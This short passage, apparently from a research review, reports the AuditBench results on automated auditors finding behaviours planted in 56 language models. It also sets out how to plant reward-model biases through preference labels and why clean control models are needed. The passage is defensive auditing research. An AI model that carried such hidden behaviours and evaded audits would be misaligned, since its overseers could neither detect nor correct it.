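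Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, repeated the exercise on a larger scale, with 56 language models and 14 planted behaviours. An automated investigator with ordinary chat access succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which generated many varied prompts, raised this to 58.0%, while sparse autoencoders helped little. Tools that used the model's internal states helped more with some models trained on documents about the behaviour than with models trained on examples of it.

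The way researchers plant a dependence can change which method seems to work. Reward models learn their biases from preference labels, so researchers should plant dependences through the labels and vary how common and how obvious those dependences are. They should also include clean models, which have no planted dependence, because otherwise an auditor who reported a length bias every time would appear to have a perfect record. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) did this when it compared text classifiers trained with and without toxic comments.
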